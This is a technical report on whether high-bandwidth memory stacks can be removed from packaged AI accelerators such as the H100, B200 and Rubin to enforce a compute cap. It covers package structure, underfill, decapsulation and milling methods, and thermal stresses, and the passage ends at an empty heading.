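# Removing high-bandwidth memory from packaged AI accelerators

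## How memory is attached to an AI accelerator

An international agreement that capped AI computing power could leave a state with more AI accelerators (the processors that train and run AI models) than the cap allowed. The state could destroy the surplus, but that is irreversible and the owners would fight it. It could lock the chips in a warehouse under inspection, but the limit would last only as long as the inspections did. Removing the chips' memory is a possible middle course. An accelerator gets its data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of vertically stacked DRAM chips placed beside the processor to supply data very quickly. Without HBM, the accelerator may be of little use for AI. The merit of the idea depends mostly on engineering questions: whether a technician can remove the memory without ruining the processor, how much the processor can still compute, and whether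 a state with advanced packaging plants could put memory back. The answers depend on how those plants attach the memory to the processor.

The processor and its memory are made as separate products, and a packaging plant later joins them. Removing the memory would therefore mean undoing a late stage of manufacture and separating parts that each worked before they were joined. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make 97% of the world's HBM, measured in wafers, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). AMD released the first product with HBM, a graphics chip for video games, in 2015. NVIDIA announced a data-center chip with HBM, the Tesla P100, a year later, and every major maker of AI chips now uses HBM, including Huawei.

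### From the lid down

The usual package for these chips is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), a family of designs from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It often has a metal lid on top. Under the lid, a film or gel called a thermal interface material carries heat from the silicon to the metal. Other versions have only a stiffening ring around the edge, so the cooler presses directly on the silicon.

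The lid is probably the smallest obstacle to removing the memory. Operators have a commercial reason to remove it, because it gets in the way of cooling. In TSMC tests, a package with a lid shed 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts of heat, while one without a lid shed 2.5 to 3.0 (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*). Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that large data-center companies were considering running NVIDIA's Rubin chips without lids.

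The logic die, which is the processor chip without its memory, sits beneath the lid next to the HBM stacks. A hard resin called mold compound fills the space around them. Microbumps, which are solder-capped copper joints tens of micrometers (µm) wide, connect the die and each stack to the interposer, and an epoxy called underfill fills the gaps between the joints. The interposer is a thin wiring layer, often silicon, that carries signals sideways between the logic die and the stacks. Larger solder bumps join the interposer to the substrate, a laminate board a few centimeters across, and solder balls join the substrate to the server's circuit board.

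The joints in the package are farther apart in the lower layers. Microbumps in a typical CoWoS package are 30 to 60 µm apart, according to *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 TSMC paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues. The bumps under the interposer are about 176 µm apart in a recent test package from the chip company Lightmatter that Ahmad and colleagues describe, and the balls under a large package can be a millimeter apart. Repair shops routinely replace parts with joints on that last scale, but the memory is attached with microbumps, which are the closest together.

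Silicon, resin and laminate also expand by different amounts when they warm, so the package bends. In *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, Hou, Lee and colleagues measured this bending in a TSMC test package 91 mm on a side. It bowed by 65 µm at room temperature and by about 150 µm at 240 °C. An HBM microbump is about 25 µm across, so heating a whole package to soften its solder can move the surface by a few times the width of the joints. Larger packages bend more. NVIDIA had reportedly planned its Rubin Ultra with four processor dies and 16 HBM stacks, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* relays a report from Taiwan's Commercial Times that warping may push the company back to two dies.

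### Why a stack needs so many connections

A stack has a base die at the bottom, which handles communication with the processor, and usually 8 or 12 DRAM dies above it. The dies are connected by copper-filled holes through the silicon (through-silicon vias) and by more microbumps between each die and the next. The DRAM dies are only 30 to 50 µm thick, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. An and Zhao (2026), in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, say this is about one twenty-fifth the thickness of ordinary DRAM and makes the dies far more likely to warp. Heat or force that loosens a stack from the interposer also acts on the dozen or so layers of joints inside the stack.

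HBM is fast mainly because it transfers data over many lines at once. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), an early version of the industry standard, divides a stack into eight independent channels with 128 data lines each, for a total of 1,024. With commands, clocks, error checking and spares, each channel has 212 signal bumps, or 1,696 per stack, not counting power, ground and test connections. The bumps occupy a 3.2 by 6.0 mm area with a minimum spacing of 55 µm, which gives a grid of roughly 7,500 positions. The standard leaves some of these empty for test probes. Removing a stack means breaking thousands of joints in this small area, all of which have to be remade to attach a replacement.

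HBM3E, the type used in accelerators of 2024 and 2025, still has 1,024 data lines. Each line runs at 9.2 to 9.8 gigabits per second, which gives over 1.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) per stack, according to a Siemens design guide (2026). The HBM4 standard, which JEDEC published in April 2025, doubles the number of lines to 2,048 and supports up to 2 TB/s per stack.

A circuit board has no room for this many connections. *Occamy* (2025) describes a research processor with HBM2E whose designers soldered the interposer directly onto a circuit board, using pads 650 µm apart. An area the size of a stack's bump field would hold about fifty such pads. Boards can have finer spacing, and the laminate substrates inside packages can have finer spacing still, but *An Open-Source Benchmark Suite of 3D-IC Testcases* (2026) gives a typical spacing of about 110 µm for laminate, compared with about 45 µm for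 a silicon interposer.

The wires are as much of a problem as the pads. On the Occamy interposer, the lines between processor and memory are 2.5 µm wide, repeat every 4.1 µm and run for less than 4.9 mm. They fill nearly all the available space. At that spacing, 1,696 signals on a single layer would need almost 7 mm, more than the length of the bump field, so the designers spread them over several layers. *PlaceIT* (2025), a study of how to lay out multi-die chips, estimates that fine microbumps on a silicon bridge allow about ten times as many wires between dies as a plain package substrate.

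In 2026 JEDEC published SPHBM4, a variant of HBM4 designed to work without fine wiring. It uses the same DRAM dies as HBM4 with a different base die. According to Tom's Hardware, it cuts the 2,048 data signals to 512 and runs each four times as fast, which allows bump spacings above 90 µm and links of up to 20 mm on ordinary laminate. SPHBM4 would not help the owner of an existing accelerator whose HBM had been removed, because the memory circuits on the accelerator's logic die are built for the wide interface.

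Two features of the standard make it easier to put memory back. Each channel has ten spare signal bumps and a procedure for rerouting around failed ones, so a stack can work with a few bad joints. The standard also fixes the interface, so any vendor's stack should work with any compliant processor, as Ahmad and colleagues point out. This compatibility may not last, because some companies are moving to custom base dies that suit only their own processors, and NVIDIA has announced custom HBM for Feynman, a future generation of its chips.

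### The order of assembly

Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, describe how TSMC builds CoWoS-S, the version with a silicon interposer. With the lid and thermal material added from Hu and colleagues, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The plant makes the interposer on a silicon wafer. It etches holes partway through the wafer, fills them with copper, builds layers of wiring on top and finishes with copper pillars that have solder caps. There are no transistors in it.
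2. Machines coat the interposer with flux and place logic dies and HBM stacks on it. These are "known-good" parts, which have already passed their tests, because one bad part can cost the whole package.
3. An oven melts the solder, which joins the parts to the interposer as it cools. This is reflow.
4. A wash clears away the flux residue.
5. Liquid resin fills the gaps under the dies and stacks, and a second bake cures it. This is the underfill.
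6. Mold compound goes around the parts, and polishing takes off the excess.
7. The plant turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer down to about 100 µm, which exposes the copper in the holes.
8. It adds solder bumps to the exposed side and cuts the wafer into separate modules.
9. It solders each module to a substrate and fits a lid with thermal material, or a ring.

The fifth step matters most for removal. Before it, only solder holds a stack in place, and a technician could in principle melt the solder and lift the stack away. This stops working once the underfill has cured, because cured epoxy does not melt. The solder still melts, at around 220 °C for common lead-free types, but the epoxy around it continues to hold the stack to the interposer.

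The manufacturing sequence is evidence for this. Step 9 is another round of soldering, after the underfill has cured, and the server maker heats the package once more to mount it on a board. If the memory came loose at soldering temperatures, no accelerator would survive these steps in working order. Hou and colleagues put their test packages through six reflows, five at 245 °C and one at 260 °C, then examined cross-sections under an electron microscope and found no detectable defects at the points most sensitive to stress. They were testing durability on a small number of mechanical samples and did not try to pull anything off. It is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, that heat alone will not free a stack and that the resin must also be cut, ground, dissolved or softened.

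The later steps make the stack harder to remove. Mold compound holds the sides of the stack, so a tool has to get through that resin before it reaches the underfill. By the end of step 7, the interposer is about as thick as a sheet of paper. Patel and colleagues note that the dies and resin above it may support the thinned wafer well enough for the plant to handle it without a separate carrier. Removing a stack and the resin around it removes part of that support, although by then the substrate is holding the interposer from below.

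Manufacturers join the parts in different ways. Patel and colleagues describe passing the whole wafer through an oven once, while An and Zhao write that today's advanced packages rely on thermocompression bonding, in which a machine joins one die at a time with controlled heat and pressure. The method matters for attaching a single new stack to a finished package, but it makes little difference to removal because the resin is present either way.

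### Interposers and bridges

The structure under the stack varies, and TSMC's *CoWoS®* page lists three versions. How each would behave when a stack is removed has to be inferred from the materials.

In CoWoS-S, the logic die and memory stacks sit on a single slab of silicon. TSMC makes these slabs up to about 2,700 mm², or 3.3 times the area a lithography machine can expose at once. Silicon is brittle, so a crack that starts under a memory stack could spread beneath the logic die.

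CoWoS-R, in volume production since 2023, uses a polymer interposer containing copper traces. The interposer is relatively flexible, so it is less likely to crack. Ahmad and colleagues report that TSMC picked CoWoS-R for a cooling experiment partly because it tolerates warping better. The interposer's weak point is probably its surface, where pulling on a stack could tear pads and fine traces out of the polymer.

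CoWoS-L combines the two. Small silicon bridges sit inside an interposer of mold compound, with wiring layers above and below, and carry most of the traffic between dies. Hu and colleagues built a CoWoS-L test package with three logic dies, eight stacks and more than ten bridges. TSMC has produced CoWoS-L in volume since 2024 and recommends it, or CoWoS-R, for anything too large for a single slab. A broken bridge might disable only the link it carries, which would make damage more local than in CoWoS-S. However, the interposer contains materials that respond differently to heat.

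Intel's alternative, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), uses small silicon bridges instead of an interposer. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) explains that these bridges sit inside the substrate, only where two dies need dense wiring. The dies and stacks sit directly on the substrate, which carries power and signals for the entire chip. There is no thin interposer to crack, but any tool that removes a stack works right against the substrate. Ahmad and colleagues expect Google to use a newer version, EMIB-T, in its ninth-generation AI processors, so this design will matter more in future.

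Packages without an interposer still use resin underfill. Ahmad and colleagues describe simulations by Unimicron, a substrate maker, in which an even simpler bridge design needed underfill to control the strain on the microbumps. The joints are also shrinking. Intel uses a 45 µm spacing in a current server processor, has validated about 36 µm on a test package and is testing 25 µm. Below that, each bump contains so little solder that short circuits and open joints become much more likely, even on a production line with new parts. Re-attaching memory to a used package would presumably be even harder.

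### Three accelerators compared

| Accelerator | HBM stacks | Memory capacity | Peak bandwidth | Package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM5 (2022) | 5 (HBM3) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | CoWoS-S |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 8 (HBM3E) | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | CoWoS-L |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 8 (HBM4) | up to 288 GB | up to 22 TB/s | CoWoS-L (inferred) |

The figures for the H100's stacks and capacity come from NVIDIA (2022), which gave a preliminary bandwidth of 3 TB/s at launch. Glenn K. Lockwood's notes on the chip list the later figure of 3.35 TB/s. The package type comes from TechInsights' *NVIDIA H100 Hopper TSMC CoWoS-S Flip Chip Ball Grid Array*. TechInsights also took apart a B200 and found eight stacks, each with eight memory dies and a controller die, in what it calls the first commercial use of CoWoS-L. The B200's capacity and bandwidth come from a weaker source, the slides in Brendan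 James Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, though the 192 GB capacity matches eight 24 GB stacks.

NVIDIA gives Rubin's memory capacity and bandwidth, and 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives the number of stacks. The package type is inferred from size, because Rubin has two processor dies near the maximum size, two more dies for input and output, and as many memory stacks as the B200.

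Bandwidth per stack has risen about fourfold across the three, from 0.67 to 2.75 TB/s. Rubin's stacks run faster than the 2 TB/s in JEDEC's HBM4 standard, so eight replacement stacks that only met the standard would supply about 16 TB/s instead of 22 TB/s.

The H100 is also relevant to partial removal because it can run with one memory position idle and with either of two generations of HBM, at least when NVIDIA configures it that way at the factory. Its logic die has room for six stacks and twelve memory controllers, but NVIDIA sells the H100 with five stacks and ten controllers in use. NVIDIA also sells a version of the same chip with HBM2e, the previous generation of memory.

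## Taking a memory stack off a finished package

No published account appears to describe anyone removing an HBM stack from a working accelerator and then running the processor. The nearest evidence comes from work with other aims. Computer makers replaced faulty chips on multichip modules before the modules left the factory. Repair shops replace parts on circuit boards. Failure-analysis laboratories open packages to find out why a chip broke, and often cut it up in the process. Workshops in China reportedly salvage the memory and throw the processors away. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that these workshops heat the packages until the solder softens, and that many stacks crack or warp.

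An inspector carrying out an agreement would need to preserve the processor but not the memory, the opposite of what those workshops want. This widens the choice of methods, because one of the safest ways to clear a part from its site destroys the part. SMT007 Magazine (2026), a trade journal for circuit-board assemblers, compares the usual methods for removing parts with underfill. The table below also includes plasma etching and sectioning, which failure analysts use.

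| Method | How it works | What survives if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Hot gas | A nozzle blows hot gas over the part until its solder melts | Stack and package |
| Infrared heating | Infrared emitters heat the part directly | Stack and package |
| Laser heating | A focused beam heats one part, with less effect on its neighbors | Stack and package |
| Softening chemicals | A solvent or softening agent weakens the resin | Stack and package |
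| Plasma etching | Reactive oxygen turns resin into gas but leaves silicon and metal | Stack and package |
| Milling | A cutter shaves the part away in thin layers | Package only |
| Sectioning | Sawing and polishing expose a slice for the microscope | Neither |

### Lid and mold compound

A technician first removes the lid, if there is one, by cutting or softening the adhesive that holds it down and then lifting. The main danger is probably the leverage from prying. *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV Based Heterogeneous Package*, a study of a package with HBM on a silicon interposer, lists lid adhesive and underfill as materials that manufacturers must choose correctly to avoid failed connections. If the wrong adhesive can strain the joints in normal use, a blade prying at one corner could strain them more. A package with only a stiffening ring has no lid to remove, and leaving the ring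 on would help keep the substrate flat during the rest of the work.

Under the lid, the tops of the logic die and the stacks are level with the mold compound around them. *Methods to Enable Fault Isolation on 2.5D Molded Interposer Packages* (Hunt, Bader and colleagues, 2021) explains that the compound steadies the joints around the edges and corners of each die and keeps out moisture and corrosion. It would therefore be best to clear only a narrow trench around the stack being removed. Part of that trench has to run between the stack and the logic die, where there is little room for a tool.

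Acid removes mold compound fairly quickly, but it also tends to corrode microbumps, bond pads and the substrate. Hunt and colleagues at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries looked for a gentler method. Their package had a silicon interposer with a large test die in the center and four smaller dies around it, and they wanted to inspect wiring at the interposer's edge. Oxygen plasma in a conventional machine was too slow to be practical. Adding carbon tetrafluoride cut the job to a few hours, but the fluorine attacked the interposer's protective coating and damaged the wiring. The team succeeded by thinning the resin to 200 µm with a laser, then removing the rest along one edge with a microwave-induced plasma, which took 12 cycles over about 11 hours. The coating survived, and the team could still trace a broken connection electrically.

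The microwave tool comes from JIACO Instruments, a Dutch company. 3D InCites' *Artifact Free Decapsulation of 2.5D and 3D Advanced Packages* (2021) describes how it works. The tool directs a narrow jet of oxygen radicals (highly reactive neutral atoms) at the package, operating at atmospheric pressure and using less than 100 watts. The radicals turn the epoxy into gas but leave behind the silica particles mixed into it, which an ultrasonic water bath then washes away. The machine dries the part and repeats the cycle, one layer at a time. The jet carries no ions to bombard the silicon, and devices still work fully after treatment, according to the article. A JIACO sales engineer wrote it, so the GlobalFoundries result is better evidence that the process is gentle.

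The closest precedent is *Physical Security Assessment of Advanced Packaging Structures*, in which Biswas, Varshney and colleagues used the JIACO plasma on an AI accelerator, the NVIDIA Tesla P100. The P100 is a 2016 chip with HBM2 in a CoWoS package. They removed the mold compound around the dies, including in the gap between a stack and the processor, and exposed the interposer below. They saw no damage in optical and electron microscope images, but they did not report running the P100 afterwards, and they list keeping a commercial chip electrically active through the process as future work. An accelerator would probably still run after the mold around a stack is cleared, but this has not been shown.

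Speed could be a problem for an agreement that covers many chips. If each stack took 11 hours, a B200 with eight stacks would occupy a machine for almost four days, and 10,000 B200s would keep 100 machines busy for a year. This estimate is rough because failure analysts want a pristine surface and Hunt and colleagues cleared only one edge. An inspector could do most of the work with a laser or a cutter and use plasma only where the package needed it.

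### The resin under the stack

Plasma cleared the P100's mold compound but left the microbumps under the stack buried. Biswas and colleagues report that too little gas entered the gap between the stack and the interposer. To reach the middle of the bump field, the radicals would have to travel at least 1.6 mm through a gap that is probably a few tens of micrometers high, etching away resin as they went. 3D InCites reports that plasma can expose microbumps cleanly when it works from above or on a cut face, where the gas can reach the resin directly.

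Most of the underfill therefore stays in place, and it rules out the usual way of removing a soldered chip. Cloutier, Danovitch and Foisy (2017), in *Electrically Testing Non-underfilled Flip Chip Assemblies*, a study from IBM and the Université de Sherbrooke, call die removal "arduous if not impossible" once underfill is present. Gaynes, Gelorme and Nah (2016), in *Multi-chip Module With Rework Capability*, an IBM patent application, describe conventional underfills as intractable and say they prevent chip removal. Both sources concern chips on laminate. The joints in the 2017 study were 100 µm across, about four times as wide as an HBM microbump, so access under a stack would probably be worse.

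The underfill makes the stack hard to remove because cured epoxy, unlike solder, does not melt again. Permanent chemical links join its molecules, so they cannot flow past each other. Heat weakens the epoxy by turning it from glassy to rubbery, but the technician also needs force to remove the stack.

SMT007 Magazine warns that underfill on a circuit board can soften or become fluid near soldering temperature, and that neighboring parts may then shift off their pads. Manufacturers design some board underfills to be removable. The epoxy in an accelerator, however, has to hold the dies in place through later soldering, so it is unlikely to flow. Salvage may be easier for the workshops if their suppliers use a weaker underfill, or none, in packages meant to be taken apart.

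A solvent might work where heat does not. In the IBM patent *Reworkable underfills for ceramic MCM C4 protection*, Coffin, Ostrander and colleagues (2013) describe an underfill that a technician can remove by soaking the module in xylene, a common solvent, at room temperature. They say this works even in gaps of 50 to 60 µm. However, the underfill is a special silicone made largely of chains with no links between them, so a solvent can carry them away. A solvent may swell fully cured epoxy but will not dissolve it in the same way.

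Stronger chemicals would have to break down the epoxy in the underfill, and they would likely also attack the mold compound, the laminate substrate, and the interposers in CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L, which all contain resin. SMT007 Magazine reports that non-reworkable underfills on circuit boards are often hard to remove chemically, and that some equipment makers object to softening agents because they can damage components or the board. Even underfills labeled "reworkable" are still extremely challenging to remove, according to I-Connect007, another trade publication.

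Repair technicians also cut the resin. In an expert discussion on Circuitnet, the equipment maker Finetech describes machine-mounted tools that cut the fillet, the bead of underfill around a part's edge. These tools would help with an HBM stack only at the perimeter, because a blade cannot pass among the thousands of closely spaced joints behind the fillet without cutting them too. If the only goal is to remove the memory, cutting the joints is acceptable as long as the blade does not touch the interposer.

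### Rework before the underfill cures

Removing a memory stack from an accelerator would be harder than IBM's long experience of replacing chips on crowded modules can suggest. *Flip-chip replacement within the constraints imposed by multilayer ceramic (MLC) modules* (Puttlitz, 1984) covers ceramic plates that carried many solder-bump chips close together. After a chip came off, a localized stream of hot gas removed the solder left on its site, even where there was very little room. Coffin and colleagues write that technicians can heat, lift and replace a chip numerous times without reducing the module's quality or reliability, and that the modules would be prohibitively expensive without such repairs.

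The well-documented successes were on ceramic modules with lead-based solder and no underfill, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Those joints could do without underfill partly because ceramic expands by 6.2 parts per million per degree Celsius, fairly close to silicon's rate of about 2.5. Organic laminate expands by 17 to 20, which puts much more stress on the joints, so manufacturers came to rely on underfill to protect them. Lead-free solder made rework harder still. It melts at 217 °C or higher, compared with 183 °C for a common tin-lead alloy, and is less ductile, so more of the stress reaches fragile layers in the chip.

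Cloutier and colleagues at IBM studied whether a factory could test bare chips on laminate before adding underfill, while technicians could still replace a bad one. The test equipment has to press on the chip to make electrical contact, which might crush the joints. Under a straight load, the joints lost less than 10% of their height. When the team tilted the load by about 3.5 degrees, some joints shrank from about 65 µm tall to 26 µm, while those at the opposite corner stretched to 76 µm. None of the sample assemblies failed electrically in 1,000 cycles of heating and cooling, though the team recommended a larger trial.

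Gaynes and colleagues propose adding the underfill early but curing it only about 30%. Their epoxy contains a fast curing agent, which gives the joints some support, and a slow one that needs a higher temperature. If a chip fails its test, a technician heats it and pulls it off, perhaps with a twist of about five degrees, then wipes away the soft residue with a solvent such as acetone. Once every chip passes, a second bake completes the cure. The application explains the chemistry but gives no trial results.

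All these methods apply before the final cure, which an accelerator in a data center has already gone through at the packaging plant. Factory rework shows that people can cleanly remove a chip held only by solder, but it provides little information about how to remove one also held by hardened epoxy.

### Melting the joints and lifting the stack

If a technician can weaken the underfill enough, the next step is to melt the solder while keeping the rest of the package as cool as possible. Hot gas is hard to confine to one stack because the logic die is right beside it. A laser is easier to aim, but SMT007 Magazine notes that its wavelength has to suit the material and that poor control can damage underfilled parts. An advertisement in Chip Scale Review (2020) offers a laser system for removing a bad die and soldering in another, which suggests that equipment exists for at least some packages.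 The advertisement gives no test results and does not mention HBM.

All these methods heat the stack from the top. The heat has to pass through all the DRAM to reach the solder joints at the bottom, so the memory probably gets hotter than the joints. The microbumps inside the stack may also melt, although resin helps hold the dies together. Semiconductor Engineering reports that manufacturers mainly use either molded underfill or a non-conductive film between the DRAM dies. If one of these inner layers fails first, the stack will split there and leave its lower dies behind.

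*Implementing selective rework for chip stacks and silicon carrier assemblies* (Bartley, Becker and colleagues, 2013), an IBM patent, describes a way to melt only the solder joints that need to separate. The manufacturer adds a metal grid to the back of each chip. A technician later warms the whole stack to just below the solder's melting point, then presses wedge-shaped tools against contacts at the chip's edges. The tools send a current through one grid, which melts the joints next to it, and the wedges push the chips apart. The patent's example has bumps 20 µm wide, close to the size of HBM joints, but the patent reports no experiment and does not mention underfill. The method also can't be used on accelerators already in use, because the grid must be built in before assembly. When IBM filed the patent in 2010, the inventors wrote that no feasible and efficient method of reworking chip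 stacks yet existed.

Gripping the stack is also awkward, because the logic die beside it leaves no room for jaws. The patent *Process and apparatus to remove closely spaced chips on a multi-chip module* describes gluing a pulling member to the chip's exposed back with an adhesive that withstands soldering temperatures. A steady pull then lifts the chip when its solder melts. Another patent, *Method of producing an article comprising a multichip assembly*, describes twisting and lifting the chip while the solder is just below its melting range, which can leave stubs of fairly even height for a replacement chip. Neither method addresses the strength of cured underfill.

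Twisting also needs space. Gaynes and colleagues suggest a twist of five degrees. Since a stack is at least 6 mm long, turning it that far would swing a corner outward by at least a quarter of a millimeter. If the long side faces the logic die across a narrower gap, the corner would hit the die.

Thin dies break easily during this work. In *Decapsulation of 3D multi-die stacked package*, Kor, Liu and colleagues tried to reach each die in a stack of four, and they note that packages warp and dies crack when analysts combine laser, mechanical and chemical techniques. An HBM stack has two or three times as many layers. The risk of breakage is a serious objection to any plan to reuse the memory, but it matters much less to an inspector who only needs to remove the stack.

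At least one company has extracted an HBM3E stack from a recent accelerator. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* examines a 36 GB Micron stack with 12 DRAM dies, taken from a B300, a successor to the B200. TechInsights does not say how it removed the stack. To study the structure, it then cut cross-sections and stripped the stack layer by layer. Its analysis includes the connection to the CoWoS-L interposer, so it may have sawn out a block of the package instead of separating the stack at its joints. The case proves that a stack can be accessed, but not that the stack or the processor can survive the operation.

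### Milling the stack away

Milling cuts the part away one thin layer at a time, without melting the solder or removing the underfill first. SMT007 Magazine recommends cold methods for underfilled parts because heat is less predictable, and it calls milling low-risk when nobody needs to save the component. Milling leaves only a little solder on the pads, and a technician can fit a new part afterwards. It fits an inspector's priorities better than any of the heating methods.

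The magazine is describing circuit boards, though, and removing a memory stack requires much more precise cutting. The HBM4 standard allows stacks up to 775 µm tall, according to Semiconductor Engineering, and earlier standards set lower limits. A cutter would have to go through roughly three quarters of a millimeter of silicon and resin and stop in the thin layer of joints above the interposer. Because the package is slightly bowed even at room temperature, the machine would need to measure the surface and follow its curve. Cutting also produces vibration and debris, which could damage the logic die.

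An inspector might be able to stop cutting sooner, partway into the base die. Milling through all the DRAM dies to that depth would destroy the memory without touching the microbumps. The rest of the base die would stay glued to the interposer, inert, and the underfill would no longer be an obstacle. Keeping the nearby mold compound supported would help. Nobody appears to have tried this on an accelerator. The cutter could smear metal across the severed connections and short-circuit the power supply, in which case the processor might not start. Still, on engineering grounds, this looks like the easiest way to disable the memory and leave the processor in place.

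Plasma etching might remove the last of the stack where a bare site is necessary. *Microwave Induced Plasma Etching for Selective Organic and Silicon Deprocessing* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a tool that removes resin with oxygen and argon. Adding carbon tetrafluoride lets the plasma etch bulk silicon as well, while leaving copper pads and silicon dioxide intact. A technician could in principle mill off most of the stack, then etch away the remaining silicon and the underfill from above. The copper and solder inside the base die would remain and need separate removal. The abstract concerns preparing samples for failure analysis and does not mention HBM, so combining milling and etching in this way is speculative.

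### Clearing the site

Removing a stack whole leaves behind broken solder, resin and perhaps torn pads. If the processor will run without the stack, this residue may not need cleaning, and the main requirement is that the exposed contacts do not short-circuit. Attaching new memory would require clean, level pads.

Cleaning is easier than removal in one respect, because the resin is now exposed. Microwave plasma could not get under the P100's stack, but it could reach the same resin from above once the stack was gone. Gaynes and colleagues suggest plasma for stubborn residue, and a removable dam around the site to keep solvent off the neighboring chips. To remove excess solder, they press textured copper foil onto the pads and heat it, which soaks up the excess and levels what remains. Their solvents would not work on fully cured epoxy, but the foil should work on any solder that the resin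 no longer covers.

Some tools trim the old joints instead of removing them. A list of patents under the classification code H01L24/799 includes a machine that separates a defective component from a substrate, cuts the remaining bumps to shape with an end mill and mounts a new component on them. Another patent on the list describes a tool with many small projections, each of which takes solder from one bump. These patents suggest that manufacturers see commercial value in reusing a site. Whether the tools could work under an HBM stack would depend on the size of the bumps and whether there is underfill between them, and the abstracts include neither detail.

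### Hybrid bonding

Future memory may use hybrid bonding, which leaves no solder to melt. A manufacturer polishes two surfaces extremely flat and presses them together so that their insulating material joins directly. Heating them, a step called annealing, then fuses the copper contacts. Adeia's *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration* says that the contacts can be less than 1 µm apart, compared with a limit of 20 to 35 µm for traditional microbumps. After annealing, nobody can separate the parts without damaging them.

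Adeia, which develops hybrid bonding technology, has shown that a bonded die can be removed for a short period before annealing. The bond is weak at first and strengthens with time and temperature, so the period lasts up to seven days at room temperature and a month or more at −20 °C. A technician can start a separation at the die's edge with a thin blade, or glue a metal stud to the back of the die and pull. The company reports that both methods worked on dies of many sizes and thicknesses without damaging the surface below, and that 95 to 100% of the reworked connections passed electrical tests. These are a vendor's own results, and even if accurate they apply only inside a factory, because a finished product has already been annealed.

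HBM still uses microbumps. The industry had expected HBM4 to need hybrid bonding for stacks of 16 dies, but JEDEC raised the height limit from 720 to 775 µm, which left enough room for solder. Semiconductor Engineering expects hybrid bonding to be widely adopted with HBM5, around the end of the decade, and possibly used before then in some stacks of 18 or 20 dies.

The effect on removal depends on where manufacturers use hybrid bonding. They currently plan to use it between the DRAM dies. A stack with hybrid bonds inside and solder underneath would come off the interposer in much the same way as today's stacks, and it might survive better because heat could not loosen its inner joints. If manufacturers instead used hybrid bonding to attach the memory directly to the processor, a technician could not melt the connection and would have to grind the memory off the surface of the logic die.

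## Damage to the logic die and the interposer

If removing memory doesn't destroy the logic die, there are three possible outcomes. The die may be intact but unusable because the package that powers and connects it is broken. The processor may still run with the remaining stacks, but with the empty site too damaged to take new memory. Or the processor may run and the site may also be able to take new memory. An inspector would want the processor to run, and would probably prefer that the site couldn't be used again.

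No published test records whether a logic die survived the removal of its HBM, and the salvage workshops do not keep the processors. Chuan Zhang writes in *The EDFAS FA Technology Roadmap Die-Level Post-Isolation Domain Technical Summary*, an NVIDIA contribution to an industry roadmap, that complex packages make it hard to prepare one die for failure analysis without damaging the other components.

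The available measurements come from assembly trials and from reliability tests, in which engineers heat and cool packages until something breaks. They show where these packages are weak and how much heat they tolerate. Removing memory also involves pulling, cutting and uneven heating, which the tests did not include.

### How far the layers move when heated

The largest difference in expansion is between silicon and the organic substrate. Silicon grows by about 2.6 parts per million per kelvin, and the substrate by about 15. Suppose both warm by 200 K, roughly the rise from room temperature to the melting point of lead-free solder. A point 25 mm from the center moves outward by 13 µm on the silicon and 75 µm on the substrate. The mismatch is

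(15 − 2.6) × 10⁻⁶ per K × 200 K × 25,000 µm ≈ 62 µm.

The solder bumps between the interposer and the substrate have to withstand this. Lee, Nam and colleagues' *Extremely Large 3.5D Heterogeneous Integration for the Next-Generation Packaging Technology* describes a Samsung test package in which these bumps are about 67 µm tall. If the layers could slide freely, the outer bumps would lean by more than 40 degrees.

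Published expansion coefficients vary somewhat. *Chip-Package Interaction and Reliability Impact on Cu/Low-k Interconnects* (Zhang, Im and colleagues, 2021) uses 2.6 for silicon and 16 for a substrate in-plane. *2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package* (Yip, Tsai and colleagues, 2023), a study from the chip designer MediaTek, gives about 4 for the silicon interposer and about 15 for the substrate. The figures from Cloutier and colleagues cited earlier are the furthest apart, at 2.5 for silicon and 17 to 20 for the substrate. Across these values, the mismatch at 25 mm ranges from 55 to 88 µm. Some substrates have a low-expansion core, which would reduce it.

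The mismatch also grows with distance from the center. On a 50 mm square interposer, it is 62 µm at the middle of each side and about 88 µm at the corners, which are 35 mm from the center. Packages are getting larger, and the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that AI accelerators have grown so much that the package is now reaching limits.

The estimate leaves out several things, most of which make the real strain on the joints smaller. Solder and resin hold the layers together, so the package bends and the joints deform much less than 62 µm. The bumps solidified at around 217 °C, so a package at room temperature is already under strain. Warming it relieves some of that strain, and cooling brings it back. The estimate also assumes an even temperature. A laser aimed at one stack would leave the substrate cooler than the silicon, which would reduce the mismatch between them but create sharp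 temperature differences within the silicon.

The joints under the memory stacks undergo less thermal mismatch because they connect silicon to silicon over a shorter distance. An HBM3 stack is about 11 mm wide, so its edge is 5.5 mm from its center. With expansion coefficients of 2.6 ppm/K for the stack and 4 ppm/K for the interposer, a 200 K rise produces a mismatch of about 1.5 µm at the edge, a fortieth of that at the joints below the interposer. The true value could differ by a few micrometers because the resin in and around a stack makes it expand more than plain silicon, as Yip and colleagues note.

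This advantage depends on the silicon interposer. CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L interposers contain polymer or mold compound, which expand more than silicon. Intel's EMIB design has no interposer, so the full mismatch acts on the microbumps. The same formula gives about 14 µm at the edge of a stack and 32 µm at the edge of a logic die 26 mm wide.

### What reliability tests measured

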